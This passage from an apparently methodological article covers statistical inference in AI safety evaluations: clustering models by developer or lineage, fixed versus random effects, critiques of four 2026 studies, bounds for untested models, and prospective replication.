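The four separate estimates are −0.39, −0.56, 0.21 and 0.22. If we treat them as four independent draws from a wider class, the standard error is 0.20 and the interval runs from −0.77 to 0.51, which contains the survey's 0.33. So we can't rule out, from the same data, that language models in general reproduce the real difference on average.

### Which groups to use

So far the clusters have been based on the developer's name, which can be a poor guide to which models are related. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. For comparison, two Meta language models, one of which appears to be built on the other, agreed on 97 per cent of such questions.

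Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, measured how often an organisation's name fails to identify related language models. They gave the same 600 prompts to 305 models from 153 organisations, converted each response into numbers that represent its meaning, and compressed these into a short list of numbers for each model. They then tested whether the lists could separate 83 pairs that Hugging Face records as related from 83 random pairs. A rule that treats two models as related if they come from the same organisation found only a third of the recorded pairs. A classifier using the best version of their method found 98 per cent of them and was right about 96 per cent of all pairs.

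Each test used only about 33 pairs, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The failure of the simple rule is also specific to public repositories, where anyone can download a language model and publish a modified version under another name. A company that trains its own commercial products from scratch is easier to treat as one cluster. But a researcher who samples from Hugging Face and clusters by organisation could miss most of the dependence.

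### Borrowing family trees from biology

Biologists deal with a similar problem. In 1985, Joe Felsenstein pointed out that species are not independent observations, because they inherit traits from common ancestors. Arcadia Science's *Phylogenies and biological foundation models* (2025) recounts his extreme case, in which two ancestors each have 100 identical descendant species, so the sample size is two rather than 200. The same would be true of 200 language models copied from two originals.

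Felsenstein's remedy, phylogenetic independent contrasts, replaces the species with differences between them. Applied to language models, it would go like this.

1. Take the two language models that split from each other most recently, and divide the difference between their unsafe rates by the square root of the combined length of their two branches.
2. Replace the pair with its common ancestor. Estimate the ancestor's rate with an average that favours the shorter branch, and lengthen the ancestor's own branch a little to allow for the error in that estimate.
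3. Repeat until only the root of the tree is left. Twelve language models give eleven differences.

The differences are independent if the tree is right and traits change as the method assumes. The method usually assumes Brownian motion, in which small random changes accumulate at a steady rate, so the variance grows in proportion to branch length. The correlation between two language models is then the share of their history they have in common.

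Clustering by developer is the simplest tree of this kind. Four branches leave the root together, and each splits into three after 91 per cent of its length. A more detailed tree could also record relationships between developers, which can change the estimate as well as its uncertainty. Suppose that A and D started from a common ancestor and that their rates correlate at 0.5. With the same total variance as before, the best estimate gives A and D less weight because they partly repeat each other. The estimate falls from 29 to 26.9 per cent, with a standard error of 7.1.

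Researchers can recover at least part of such a tree from the models' behaviour alone. In *PhyloLM*, Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) gave language models the openings of short texts and compared the first four characters of their continuations. They used these comparisons to build family trees for 111 open and 45 closed models, and the trees largely separated the known families. For five descendants of Mistral 7B, the reconstructed tree matched the documented one exactly. A year later, Wu and colleagues built a similar tree without access to release dates, and it roughly followed the order in which the families appeared.

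A tree that groups language models sensibly may still be unsuitable for correcting a standard error. The standard tree-building method places every language model at the tip of a branch, which assumes that no model in the data is an ancestor of another. Yax and colleagues note that Mistral 7B is an ancestor of several language models in their data and should sit where branches split. When they used code fragments instead of mathematical text, the Mistral tree kept its shape but its root moved to the wrong place. The position of the root determines how much history two language models share in the tree.

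Merging and distillation create a deeper problem, because a tree gives every descendant a single parent. A developer who merges two language models by averaging their weights produces a model with two parents, and Yax and colleagues left merging for later research. Distillation can also give a model two parents, though less visibly. DeepSeek's distilled versions of Qwen took their starting weights from Alibaba's Qwen and their training examples from a DeepSeek language model. Wu and colleagues found that these versions sit near Qwen on their map, so a tree built from that map would record Qwen as the parent and omit the DeepSeek model, even though the distilled versions' unsafe rates could resemble either parent's.

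It is also hard to tell from a tree whether models share an ancestor or were trained in similar ways. OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models have different developers, but Yax and colleagues found them mixed together in one part of the tree. All three learned from versions of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages. The reason two language models are alike may not matter for a standard error, provided they are alike in the trait under study, but it does matter if the researcher reads branch length as time since a common ancestor.

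The assumption of steady change looks even less realistic. Wu and colleagues further trained a Llama language model on different numbers of mathematics problems and measured how far it moved from the original. Ten examples moved it by 0.69, and 10,000 examples by only 0.80. Their tree also suggests that Qwen and Gemma changed faster than Llama. Unsafe rates may change even less steadily. A developer can train a language model to refuse dangerous requests without changing much else about it, so two models that are close together on a map of general behaviour could have very different unsafe rates.

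Finally, the tree may be impossible to check. Most records on Hugging Face don't name a valid parent, and commercial developers rarely publish which models they distilled from. A researcher can estimate a tree from the models' behaviour, but twelve rates of unsafe answers are too few to test whether that tree explains how the rates vary. According to Arcadia Science, some of Felsenstein's reviewers wanted a method that worked without a tree, and he refused to offer one.

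For a small study, behavioural similarity is more useful as a check on the groups. If it suggested that A and D had built their products on the same base model, the researcher could combine them into one cluster and recalculate. The standard error of the 29 per cent would rise to 7.81 percentage points, and three clusters would leave only 2 degrees of freedom. The 95 per cent interval would run from about −5 to 63 per cent, although an unsafe rate cannot be negative.

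## Choosing fixed or random effects for language models in a regression

A researcher who analyses several language models in one regression must enter them as *fixed effects* or *random effects*. This choice determines which population the standard error describes, though many researchers treat it as a technical detail. With fixed effects, the claim covers only the language models in the study. A researcher who uses random effects treats those models as draws from a superpopulation and makes a claim about that superpopulation.

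Suppose she tests whether a role-play instruction makes six language models give more unsafe answers. Her statistical model is

Yᵢⱼ = αᵢ + βᵢTᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

where Yᵢⱼ is 1 if response j from language model i is unsafe and 0 if it is safe, and Tᵢⱼ is 1 if the request included the instruction. The *intercept* αᵢ is the unsafe rate without the instruction, the *slope* βᵢ is the amount by which the instruction raises that rate, and eᵢⱼ is the noise in a single response.

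If the language models are fixed, the six slopes are constants and she estimates their average. Repeating the study means collecting new responses from the same six. If they are random, she adds the assumption

βᵢ = β + bᵢ

where the bᵢ are independent deviations with mean zero and variance τ². She now estimates β, the average effect in the process that produced the six, and repeating the study means testing six other language models. This requires the same conditions as any other claim about a process, and she can't make them true by typing a different formula into her software.

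### Clark's language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

Herbert Clark (1973) described a common mistake in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*. Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether people read nouns faster than verbs. She asks 50 people to read 20 nouns and 20 verbs, finds that they read the nouns faster, and calculates a standard error from the differences between people. Another 50 people would probably give much the same result with the same words. But her nouns may happen to be shorter or more familiar than most, and another 20 could reverse the result. Her standard error therefore supports a conclusion about these 40 words, but not about nouns and verbs in general. Clark wanted psychologists to treat both people and words as random, so that the test would allow for new words as well as new people.

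In AI research, the prompts usually correspond to Clark's people and the language models to his words, as in Evan Miller's method. A researcher with thousands of prompts can estimate very precisely how much a role-play instruction raises the unsafe rates of six language models. If she then uses the same standard error to conclude that it raises the unsafe rates of language models in general, she commits Clark's fallacy.

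Fixed effects are acceptable if the claim is only about the six models in the study. For a claim about a wider population of models, random effects correct the standard errors, but they do not make the six a random sample of that population. Psychology experiments that use words as stimuli have the same limitation, because psychologists seldom chose the words at random.

### Three intervals from the same six effects

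Suppose the instruction raises the six models' unsafe rates by an estimated 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 percentage points, each with a standard error of 1 point. If the rates are near 50 per cent, 5,000 responses per model with the instruction and 5,000 without it would give about this precision. The average effect is 7 points.

With fixed effects, only measurement error counts. The standard error of the average is √(6 × 1²)/6, or 0.41, and the 95 per cent interval is

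7 ± 1.96 × 0.41 = 6.2 to 7.8

With random effects, she uses the differences between the six effects. Their squared distances from 7 add up to 70, so their sample variance is s² = 70/5 = 14. (This includes the measurement variance of 1, which leaves an estimate of 13 for τ².) The standard error is √(14/6), or 1.53. With 5 degrees of freedom the multiplier is 2.57, and the interval for β is

7 ± 2.57 × √(14/6) = 3.1 to 10.9

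She may also want to know what would happen if she tested one more language model. A *prediction interval* answers this by adding the new language model's own variance to the uncertainty about the mean:

7 ± 2.57 × √(14 × (1 + 1/6)) = −3.4 to 17.4

| What she wants to know | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|
| The average effect in these six language models | 6.2 to 7.8 |
| The average effect in the process that produced them | 3.1 to 10.9 |
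| The measured effect in one further language model | −3.4 to 17.4 |

The prediction interval includes zero even though all six effects are positive. If she knew that measured effects were normally distributed with a mean of 7 and a variance of 14, the interval would be only −0.3 to 14.3. It is wider because she has to estimate the mean and variance from six language models.

Collecting a hundred times as many responses would lower the second interval's standard error only from 1.53 to 1.47. Using sixty language models with the same variance would lower it to 0.48, but the prediction interval would still run from −0.5 to 14.5. Someone deciding whether to trust a particular new product should therefore look at the prediction interval, even if the study estimates the average precisely.

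### Random intercepts and random slopes

Many researchers who want to generalise add a *random intercept*, written as (1 | model) in popular statistical software. It lets the αᵢ vary, so some language models can be less safe than others to begin with, but it assumes the treatment has the same effect β on all of them.

This assumption has a large effect on the standard error. Every language model in the example answers both with and without the instruction, so its intercept cancels when she compares the two conditions. If she analyses the 60,000 individual responses with a random intercept, the standard error is again 0.41. The differences between the six slopes go into the noise term, where they raise the variance by only about 0.1 per cent, and the regression averages that noise over 60,000 responses as if they were independent. Her interval is still 6.2 to 7.8, even though she treated the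 language models as random.

A claim about the effect in other language models requires a *random slope*, which lets βᵢ vary across models. The software formula becomes `(1 + treatment | model)`, and the standard error rises to 1.53.

A random intercept is enough in three situations, so a reader has to check the design as well as the formula.

- The researcher first averages the responses, so that her data contain one rate per language model and condition. The differences between the slopes are then nearly all the noise that remains among the twelve rates. The result is the same as a paired t-test, with a standard error of 1.53.
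- The outcome is already a difference, such as the change in each language model's unsafe rate. An intercept for this outcome is a slope for the original one.
- The treatment varies only between units. If three language models have open weights and three have closed weights, no single language model has an effect of openness that the data could show.

### Four studies from 2026

Researchers make this choice in quite different ways. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models can tell their own words from a user's. Temkit's *AMEL* (2026) examines how the earlier verdicts in a conversation affect a language model's next verdict. Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026), in *DEPART*, analysed scores on 15 benchmarks to explain why language models do better in some human languages than in others. Morosi, Pantelidou and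 colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared how people and language models interpret sentences with "if".

| Study | Language models | How they enter the analysis | Population behind the main standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranjan and colleagues | 6, from two families | Fixed, with a random intercept as a check | These six |
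| Temkit | 12, from six developers | Fixed in the headline interval, with a random intercept in a second analysis | These twelve |
| Uppadhyay and colleagues | 7, from four developers | Random intercept, and a random slope for one predictor | These seven, for the most important predictor |
| Morosi and colleagues | 25 | Random intercept, as if each were a person | A wider class of language models |

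#### A check that could hardly fail

In one experiment, Ranjan and colleagues asked language models to repeat a word. The models sometimes produced a different word, an error the researchers call a reading hallucination. Splitting the task over several turns of conversation reduced the odds of this error by about 83 per cent (a coefficient of −1.80 on the log-odds scale).

To confirm that this result did not depend on treating the language models as fixed, the researchers repeated the analysis with a random intercept for each one. The coefficient was again −1.80, with a standard error of 0.16. They call the second analysis more conservative because it treats the six language models as a sample from a broader population. But it lets only the general level of errors vary between them, and still assumes that splitting the task has the same effect on each. In fact, errors fell from 63.2 to 10.4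 per cent in the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 and rose from 0 to 14.6 per cent in the 27-billion-parameter version. A random slope would have allowed for this difference. The agreement between the two analyses is therefore weak evidence that the effect generalises.

The second experiment has the same limitation on a larger scale. It collected 72,000 judgements about whether a word came from the user or the language model. The odds of a correct answer were 2.57 times higher for the user's words, with an interval from 2.48 to 2.66. An interval this narrow applies to repeating the test with the same six language models.

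The study's supplement states that the effects are specific to the six tested language models, and that a claim about the broader population would need many more models. The abstract goes further, stating that the results implicate the number of active parameters rather than the total number. Llama 4 is the only one of the six that uses just some of its parameters for each word, so this claim depends on a single language model.

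#### A small share of the variance

Temkit asked twelve language models for yes-or-no verdicts on 63 items, such as pieces of code or forum comments. Each one judged every item in a fresh conversation and again after 5 to 50 earlier verdicts. The outcome is the change in the probability of a particular verdict, so here a random intercept does let the effect vary between language models. The average change was −5.4 percentage points. (The definition and the discussion disagree about which direction a negative score means, but this doesn't affect the standard error.)

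In the second analysis, differences between language models account for 2.6 per cent of the variance and differences between items for 6.6 per cent. Temkit concludes that the choice of items matters more than the choice of language model for an individual score. The choice of language model matters more for the average score, because the study has 63 items and only twelve language models. Dividing each share by the number of items or models gives 0.10 for items and 0.22 for language models, so language models add about twice as much to the variance of the average as items do.

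The 2.6 per cent share also obscures how much the effect varies between language models. Their twelve average changes run from −12.9 to +3.2 points, with a standard deviation of 5.1, almost as large as the overall average. Temkit's headline interval corresponds to roughly −7 to −4 points and comes from resampling the items while keeping the language models fixed. If we treat the twelve averages as independent draws, the interval for the mean is −8.7 to −2.3 points, and the prediction interval for one more language model is −17 to +6. Even these intervals may be too narrow, because both positive averages come from Alibaba's Qwen family, so the draws may not be independent.

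Temkit's wording fits the narrower interval. The study does not extrapolate to families it did not test, and it calls finding the effect at every provider "a coverage observation". It counts five providers because it groups together the Meta and Alibaba language models, which ran on local computers. The advice to judge each important item in a fresh conversation does apply to other language models, but a precaution needs less evidence than an estimate of the average effect.

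#### A slope for the wrong predictor

Uppadhyay and colleagues included a random slope only for tokenizer fertility, which is the average number of pieces into which a language model splits a word. The slope was worth including because, although fertility seemed to have little average effect on reasoning tests, the effect typically differed between language models by about 6 accuracy points in either direction. They rightly warn that an analysis with only fixed effects would have missed this variation.

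The most important predictor in the study measures how closely a language model's internal representation of a language resembles its representation of English. An increase of one standard deviation is associated with accuracy 9.4 points higher on reasoning tests, with a 90 per cent interval from 7.4 to 11.6. This predictor has no random slope. According to the appendix, the predictors other than fertility describe languages alone, so a separate slope for each model would imply that "each model has its own typology". That is a good reason to omit the slope for a predictor such as a language's grammatical distance from English. It doesn't apply to similarity of representation, which the paper describes as a property of a language model and a language together.

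The missing slope could matter a lot. If the effect of similarity varied between language models as much as the effect of fertility does, with a standard deviation of 5.8 points, that variation alone would give the average effect a 90 per cent interval from 5.1 to 13.7. The interval for one new language model would run from about −3 to 21. The appendix reports that adding slopes didn't improve predictions for languages left out of the analysis, but that result doesn't show how well the findings carry over to a new language model.

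Uppadhyay and colleagues therefore claim more than their standard error supports. They recommend similarity to English as an easy way to rank checkpoints by expected ability in other languages. Anyone who follows this advice will use it on new checkpoints, but the interval from 7.4 to 11.6 mainly describes the seven in the study.

#### Language models as participants

Morosi and colleagues compared 25 language models with 313 people in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. Most people take "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you $50" to mean they will get no money if they don't mow it. They often take "If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven" to mean the pizza is there either way. The critical questions tested whether language models draw the same conclusions. In the regression, each language model counts as one more participant.

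This design is reasonable for comparing the two groups because each participant is either a person or a language model, so a random intercept is enough. Language models did much worse than people on the critical questions, with a coefficient of −3.50 and a standard error of about 0.32. The standard error assumes that language models vary around their average as much as people vary around theirs. Because 313 of the 338 participants are people, they mostly determine the estimate of this shared variance. If language models vary more than people, the standard error is too small, but it would have to be more than five times larger for the confidence interval to include zero.

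There is less support for another result, from the analysis of all the questions, that language models lose more accuracy than people between the easy control questions and the critical ones. The coefficient is 26 times its standard error, but every participant answered both kinds of question, so the regression needs a random slope for control versus critical questions, which it lacks. The researchers' separate analysis of the language models shows how much such effects can vary. On the critical questions, Llama 3.3 gave the expected answer to 97 per cent of the lawn type and 17 per cent of the pizza type, while Falcon 7-B scored 6 and 47 per cent. Letting the difference between the lawn and pizza types vary by language model greatly improved the fit.

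The discussion states that "as an overall class, LLMs do not align with human responses". A claim about a class calls for a random-effects analysis, so the wording matches the statistical model. But the 25 models may not represent that class. They include GPT-5 as well as DistilBERT, a small system for finding answers in a passage, which got none of the critical questions right. Most of them also follow one of two fixed strategies. Twelve treat "if" as it works in formal logic and eight always read it as "if and only if", so the average for the class describes neither group well.

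### Estimating a variance from six or seven language models

Even if the language models were perfect random draws, six would say little about how much language models differ. For normally distributed effects, the 95 per cent interval for a variance is

(n − 1)s²/χ²_upper to (n − 1)s²/χ²_lower

where the two χ² values cut off 2.5 per cent at each end of the chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For six language models they are 12.83 and 0.83. In the role-play example, the standard deviation of the measured effects is 3.7 points, and the interval runs from 2.3 to 9.2. Seven language models are only slightly better, with limits of 0.64 and 2.2 times the estimate.

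The same calculation applies roughly to the intraclass correlation of 0.36 that Ranjan and colleagues report for reading hallucinations. With six language models, the data are compatible with values from about 0.18 to 0.77. The researchers describe such figures as "indicative rather than precise". The real uncertainty is probably greater, because two pairs of the models are versions of the same Gemma system.

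A variance estimated from only a few language models can depend heavily on one of them. Uppadhyay and colleagues report that differences between language models account for 66.7 per cent of the variance on tests of understanding. Their seven models range from 3.5 billion to 122 billion parameters. Leaving out the largest would reduce the variance of the models' average scores on these tests by about half. The 66.7 per cent therefore partly reflects the researchers' choice of both very small and very large models.

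The estimate of τ² can also be zero by chance. Suppose the true effects of the role-play instruction had a standard deviation of 1 point, the same as the measurement error. In about 22 per cent of studies with six language models, the measured effects would vary less than expected from measurement error alone. The usual methods would then estimate τ² as zero, and the researcher would again get a standard error of 0.41, even though she had included a random slope.

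#### Small-sample corrections

A small-sample correction solves part of the problem. Programs for mixed-effects regression (regression with both fixed and random effects) often use the multiplier 1.96, especially for yes-or-no outcomes. In the example, this gives an interval of 4.0 to 10.0, and intervals computed this way would contain the true mean only about 89 per cent of the time. Some programs also estimate the variance by ordinary maximum likelihood, which here divides the sum of squares by 6 instead of 5 and narrows the interval further. Restricted maximum likelihood divides by 5, and the Satterthwaite and Kenward–Roger methods estimate the degrees of freedom. In this simple design, they restore the interval of 3.1 to 10.9. This wider interval accounts for having only six language models, but the variance estimate is no more precise.

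#### Priors

A Bayesian analysis can add information through a prior, which describes how plausible each value of τ is before the researcher sees the data. If she thinks that τ, the standard deviation of the effects, is almost certainly below 10 points, she can use a half-normal prior with a scale of 5. The most probable value of τ after seeing the six effects is then 3.4 points, compared with 2.3 for a scale of 1. The choice of prior matters here because there are only six language models. With hundreds, the two priors would lead to almost the same answer. She should base the prior on earlier studies of similar treatments if she can, and show the results for more than one prior.

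The variance also affects the estimates for individual language models, because a random-effects analysis pulls each one towards the average. With τ² at 13 and a measurement variance of 1, each effect ends up at 13/14 of its original distance from the average, so the largest falls from 12 to 11.6. If the prior reduced τ to 0.5, that fraction would be only a fifth, and the largest effect would fall to 8. Uppadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that the prior "aggressively" shrinks their separate slopes in this way.

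Shrinkage is a common reason for using random effects when the units were not sampled at random. Uppadhyay and colleagues chose random effects partly because many of their language-benchmark combinations have very little data, so fixed effects would overfit. This is a sensible way to get steadier estimates for the seven language models in the study, but it doesn't make those seven a sample from a larger population of models.

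### Why a good fit doesn't show that the language models were draws

Researchers often defend a random effect by showing that it improves the fit. When Morosi and colleagues removed the random intercept from their analysis of 25 language models, the fit became much worse (χ² = 916 on one degree of freedom). This is overwhelming evidence that the models differ in accuracy, but it does not show that they were randomly sampled, because the result would be the same if someone had picked these 25 models by hand for their varied accuracy.

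A measure of fit compares the statistical model with the data in the study, so it cannot test the assumption that the language models were draws from a larger population. Suppose the six in the role-play example come from a list of 30, and the researcher tested them because users had complained that role-play made them unsafe. The instruction has no effect on the other 24. Her effects are still 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12, a normal distribution fits them well, and her interval for the average is still 3.1 to 10.9. The true average over the list is 42/30, or 1.4 points, but no plot or test based on the six could reveal that the interval misses it.

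Leaving out one language model at a time and predicting it from the others is a more demanding check, but it can't detect selection bias either, because users also complained about the model she leaves out. To test the assumption, she needs language models whose selection had nothing to do with the effect. She could publish her prediction interval, then choose some of the other 24 at random and measure them. One result between −3.4 and 17.4 would be very weak evidence for the assumption, because almost any plausible effect lies in that range. But if she tested ten and found an effect near zero in every one, she would have good reason to conclude that her first six were not draws from the same population.

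## What to report when no sampling assumption holds

Most researchers who test a few well-known language models choose them by hand. Without a lottery they have no inclusion probabilities, and the repairs for non-random samples need far more data than twelve language models provide. A researcher may also be unwilling to defend the assumptions behind a claim about a process. She can still report the following, none of which uses the standard error of 3.51:

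1. each language model's own rate, with its measurement error
2. the spread of the rates, and how much their average depends on any one developer
3. the range that must contain the average over a stated list, under explicit assumptions about the language models she didn't test
4. a prediction about later releases, if she wants to make a claim about them.

### The results for the twelve

Readers first need to know exactly what the evaluator tested. The Canadian government's advice, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, recommends specifying each system's configuration as well as reporting uncertainty. For a commercial language model, that means the version, settings and test dates, because the company may change the product without changing its name.

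| Developer | Unsafe answers (%), with 95 per cent measurement error | Average of the other three developers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 ± 1.4, 44 ± 1.4, 48 ± 1.4 | 24.0 |
| B | 20 ± 1.1, 24 ± 1.2, 28 ± 1.2 | 30.7 |
| C | 10 ± 0.8, 14 ± 1.0, 18 ± 1.1 | 34.0 |
| D | 30 ± 1.3, 34 ± 1.3, 38 ± 1.3 | 27.3 |

She should also say whether the measurement error covers new prompts or only new responses to the same prompts. In AI 800-3, NIST, the US standards institute, similarly distinguishes a language model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy across the larger population of similar questions.

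She can report the spread of the rates, which run from 10 to 48 per cent with a standard deviation of 12.2 points. These figures describe the twelve models and require no assumption about where they came from.

The last column of the table shows the average when the researcher leaves out one developer at a time. Without developer A, it is (24 + 14 + 34)/3 = 24 per cent. Without developer C, it is (44 + 24 + 34)/3 = 34 per cent. So if she had lacked an account with one of the developers, she would have reported a figure between 24 and 34 per cent instead of 29.

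This check can reveal that a conclusion is fragile. Moody and Lott had claimed that laws making it easier to carry a gun reduce homicide. *Estimating the Effect of US Concealed Carry Laws on Homicide* (2024) makes a similar check on their work and reports that their results are highly sensitive to the removal of a small number of observations.

Passing the check is much weaker evidence. The range from 24 to 34 is not a confidence interval, and a fifth developer whose three products averaged 90 per cent would raise the average to 41.2. A formula called the jackknife turns the four averages into a standard error of 6.45, the same as treating the developers as clusters, but both methods assume that the four are a sample of developers. We also learn little from the check when there are few developers to leave out. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, draws on a study with more than 500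 benchmark runs of 14 leading AI models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. More runs would make each model's result more precise, but there would still be only three developers.

### Bounds for the untested language models

Suppose again that 32 language models are eligible, eight from each developer, and that the researcher picked her twelve by hand. The tested rates add up to 348. She knows nothing about the other 20 except that a rate can't be below 0 or above 100 per cent. If all 20 had a rate of 0, the average over the list would be

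348/32 = 10.9 per cent

and if all 20 had a rate of 100, it would be

(348 + 20 × 100)/32 = 73.4 per cent

Apart from measurement error, the true average must lie between these two figures. That range is wide, but it is enough to answer some questions. If a regulator required the average over the 32 to be below 10 per cent, the researcher could report that the list fails, whatever the results for the untested language models would be.

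To get a narrower range, she has to limit how different the untested language models can be. Let K be the largest difference she allows between the average of the untested ones and the average of the tested ones. The untested ones make up 20/32, or 0.625, of the list, so the average over the list lies within

29 ± 0.625 × K

as long as the untested average stays between 0 and 100. With K = 10, the untested ones average between 19 and 39 per cent, and the whole list averages between 22.75 and 35.25.

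| K (points) | Average of the 20 untested (%) | Average of all 32 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 29 |
| 5 | 24 to 34 | 25.9 to 32.1 |
| 10 | 19 to 39 | 22.75 to 35.25 |
| 20 | 9 to 49 | 16.5 to 41.5 |
| 30 | 0 to 59 | 10.9 to 47.75 |
| No limit | 0 to 100 | 10.9 to 73.4 |

A researcher should publish the whole table of results, not only the row she prefers. In *How Do Right-To-Carry Laws Affect Crime Rates?*, Manski and Pepper recommend this for research on gun laws, where small changes in the data or the statistical model can reverse a result. They draw conclusions under a range of assumptions, because stronger assumptions give sharper answers but are harder to believe.

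A value of K that is plausible for one outcome may be implausible for another. Manski and Pepper use Maryland to estimate what would have happened in Virginia without its 1989 law. *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025) finds that, for the same two states, Maryland's murder rate may be a plausible guide to Virginia's, but the assault rates moved very differently. Similarly, twelve famous language models might resemble the rest of the list in how often they make factual mistakes, but not in how often they help with something dangerous.

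### How a lottery would calibrate K

Kline and Masten start from the same bound K and use random sampling to work out how large K needs to be, a method they call *design-based sensitivity analysis*. They argue that random sampling makes a large difference between the sampled and unsampled units unlikely, but never guarantees a small one. Here is how the method works for a sample of twelve from the list of 32.

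1. Fill in the 20 missing rates with any values from 0 to 100.
2. Consider every possible sample of twelve from the 32, of which there are about 226 million. Find the share of samples in which the sampled and unsampled averages differ by no more than K.
3. Do the same for every other way of filling in the missing rates, and keep the lowest share.
4. Find the smallest K for which this lowest share is at least 95 per cent, and read off the range for that K.

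Nobody can do all of this by brute force, so Kline and Masten use optimisation software. In a test on a ten-unit experiment, an exact method took about 34 hours and an approximate one took about four minutes, and the results were very similar.

A rough calculation with this method puts the average over the list between about 11 and 48 per cent. The worst case is close to one in which about half of the missing rates are 0 per cent and the rest are 100, and with a normal approximation K then has to be about 30. The usual interval for a simple random sample was much narrower, from 22.9 to 35.1 per cent. It corresponds to a K of 9.8, because it assumes that the untested rates vary about as much as the tested ones.

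Much of the extra width comes from allowing rates as high as 100 per cent. If the researcher could rule out rates above 60 per cent, the same calculation would give a K of about 18 and a range from 18 to 40. Kline and Masten stress that such limits are real assumptions about the units and not technical details.

The method also gives a *breakdown point*, the largest K at which a conclusion still holds. Kline and Masten apply the method to an experiment with ten day-care centres, six of which introduced a fine for parents who collected their children late. The centres with the fine had 13 more late parents a week. The 90 per cent range for the effect is about −6 to 22, which includes zero. But the random assignment had at least a 65 per cent chance of making the two groups similar enough to rule out a negative effect.

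#### Without a lottery

If the researcher chose the twelve by hand, she can't carry out the second step, because there is no set of equally likely samples. The range for each K and the breakdown point are still arithmetically correct. Suppose her main conclusion is that the 32 average more than 20 per cent. This holds as long as 29 − 0.625 × K is above 20, so the breakdown point is K = 14.4. To overturn the conclusion, the untested language models would have to average less than 14.6 per cent, which would make them about as safe as developer C's. A reader may find that unlikely, since only five of the 20 come from developer C.

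But if the other developers' untested products are small language models that can't follow a dangerous request, the reader may find it quite plausible. The data can't settle this, so she has to explain what she knows about the 20, such as their age, size and safety training.

Without random sampling, the method doesn't supply a value for K or the probability that a given K is large enough. It also doesn't show which part of a range is most likely to contain the average, and it covers only the 32 models on the list. If K is too small, the range can exclude the true average. In Kline and Masten's example, the values 0.1, 0 and 0.2 are visible and 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5 are hidden. Someone who saw only the first three might think K = 0.2 was generous and conclude that the average of all six lies between 0.05 and 0.20, when it is actually 0.417.

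A K of 10 deserves particular suspicion because it gives almost the same range as the usual interval for a random sample. A researcher who picks it without a reason has in effect assumed that her choice of models was as good as a random sample.

### The conventional standard error as a benchmark for noise

Some researchers who know all this still report the 3.51, but only as a rough idea of how much an average of twelve numbers this varied could move by chance, not as a description of a population. The US Centers for Disease Control similarly publish standard errors for death counts, even though the counts are complete. They calculate these errors as if deaths followed a Poisson process, in which a count of 100 has a standard error of 10.

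If we split the twelve language models into two random halves, each half's average will typically be 3.51 points from the overall average of 29, and the two halves will typically differ by twice that, or 7.02 points. These figures are exact and involve no models beyond the twelve. If a researcher notices that the six newest models average 2 points less than the six oldest, she shouldn't base a theory on that difference, because a random split would often produce a larger one.

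The benchmark of 7.02 is misleading when the groups follow developers. There are only three ways to put two developers on each side, and they give differences of 0, 10 and 20 points, so the typical difference (their root mean square) is 12.9. The 20-point gap between the open language models of A and D and the closed ones of B and C is nearly three times that benchmark, even though one of the three possible divisions produces it.

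A better benchmark comes from repeating the same comparison where no effect should exist. *Bracketing in the Comparative Interrupted Time-Series Design to Address Concerns about History* (2019), a study of the repeal of Missouri's handgun purchaser law, uses the death-count standard errors but also estimates the "effect" of an imaginary repeal in other states. In one set of 38 states that includes Missouri, only two had a larger estimate than Missouri's, and in a second set of 37, one did.

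The larger problem is how people read a standard error, which pollsters have dealt with for decades. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) admits in *Building trust through more realistic expectations* that the margin of error is usually too small and makes polls look more precise than they are. AAPOR (2016) allows a pollster without a random sample to report a measure of precision only if the pollster describes in detail the statistical model, how they validated its assumptions, and how they calculated the measure. A researcher who reports "29 ± 3.51" with no explanation would not meet that standard.

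Dominitz and Manski (2024) want polls to report a total margin of error, the square root of the largest possible mean square error, which counts bias as well as sampling error. For the 32 language models with K = 10, the 29 per cent could be wrong by up to 6.25 points because of the untested models, and the measurement error of 0.18 adds almost nothing. The total is therefore 6.25, compared with 3.51 for the conventional figure. With no limit on K, the total is 44.4.

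If she wants to keep the 3.51, she can call it "the typical difference between the average of a random six of these models and the average of all twelve". Few readers would mistake that for a margin of error on language models in general.

### Predicting later releases

Bounds can't cover language models that nobody has built yet. For those, a researcher can write down a prediction and test it when the models come out. This is *prospective replication*, and it suits AI research because developers release new models often and a saved test is easy to run again.

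From the twelve rates, she might make two predictions about the next language model from each developer. The first is that the unsafe rates, from highest to lowest, will be in the order A, D, B, C. If the developer's name carried no information about the rate, this order would occur once in 24 times. If the developers' current averages persist and their new models vary around those averages with a standard deviation of 4 points, it would occur nearly 90 per cent of the time. The second prediction is that the four rates will average between 20 and 40 per cent.

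If a new training method lowers every developer's rate by 10 points, the order of the developers may stay the same while the average drops to 19. She would learn that the differences between developers last longer than the general level, which she couldn't have learned from one round of tests.

Before the releases appear, she needs to decide whether a small, cheap version of a product counts, which date determines what is "next", and what happens if a developer releases nothing. *Constraints on generality statements are needed to define direct replication* points out that people often can't agree afterwards whether a replication was direct, and that stating the limits of a finding in advance removes the ambiguity. She should also test every release that meets the rules, and keep the prompts private so that developers can't train on them.

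One successful forecast is modest evidence that a forecaster is reliable. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that a good track record could justify some confidence in evaluators' forecasts of future AI systems, but that no such records existed. They also worry that there may be too few generations of systems to build one before the systems become dangerous. The record needs to be long because a forecaster who is right only 75 per cent of the time would still get ten independent forecasts in a row right about 6 per cent of the time. Four developers' releases in the same season aren't four independent tests, since they may all reflect the same new technique, so ten independent tests could take years.

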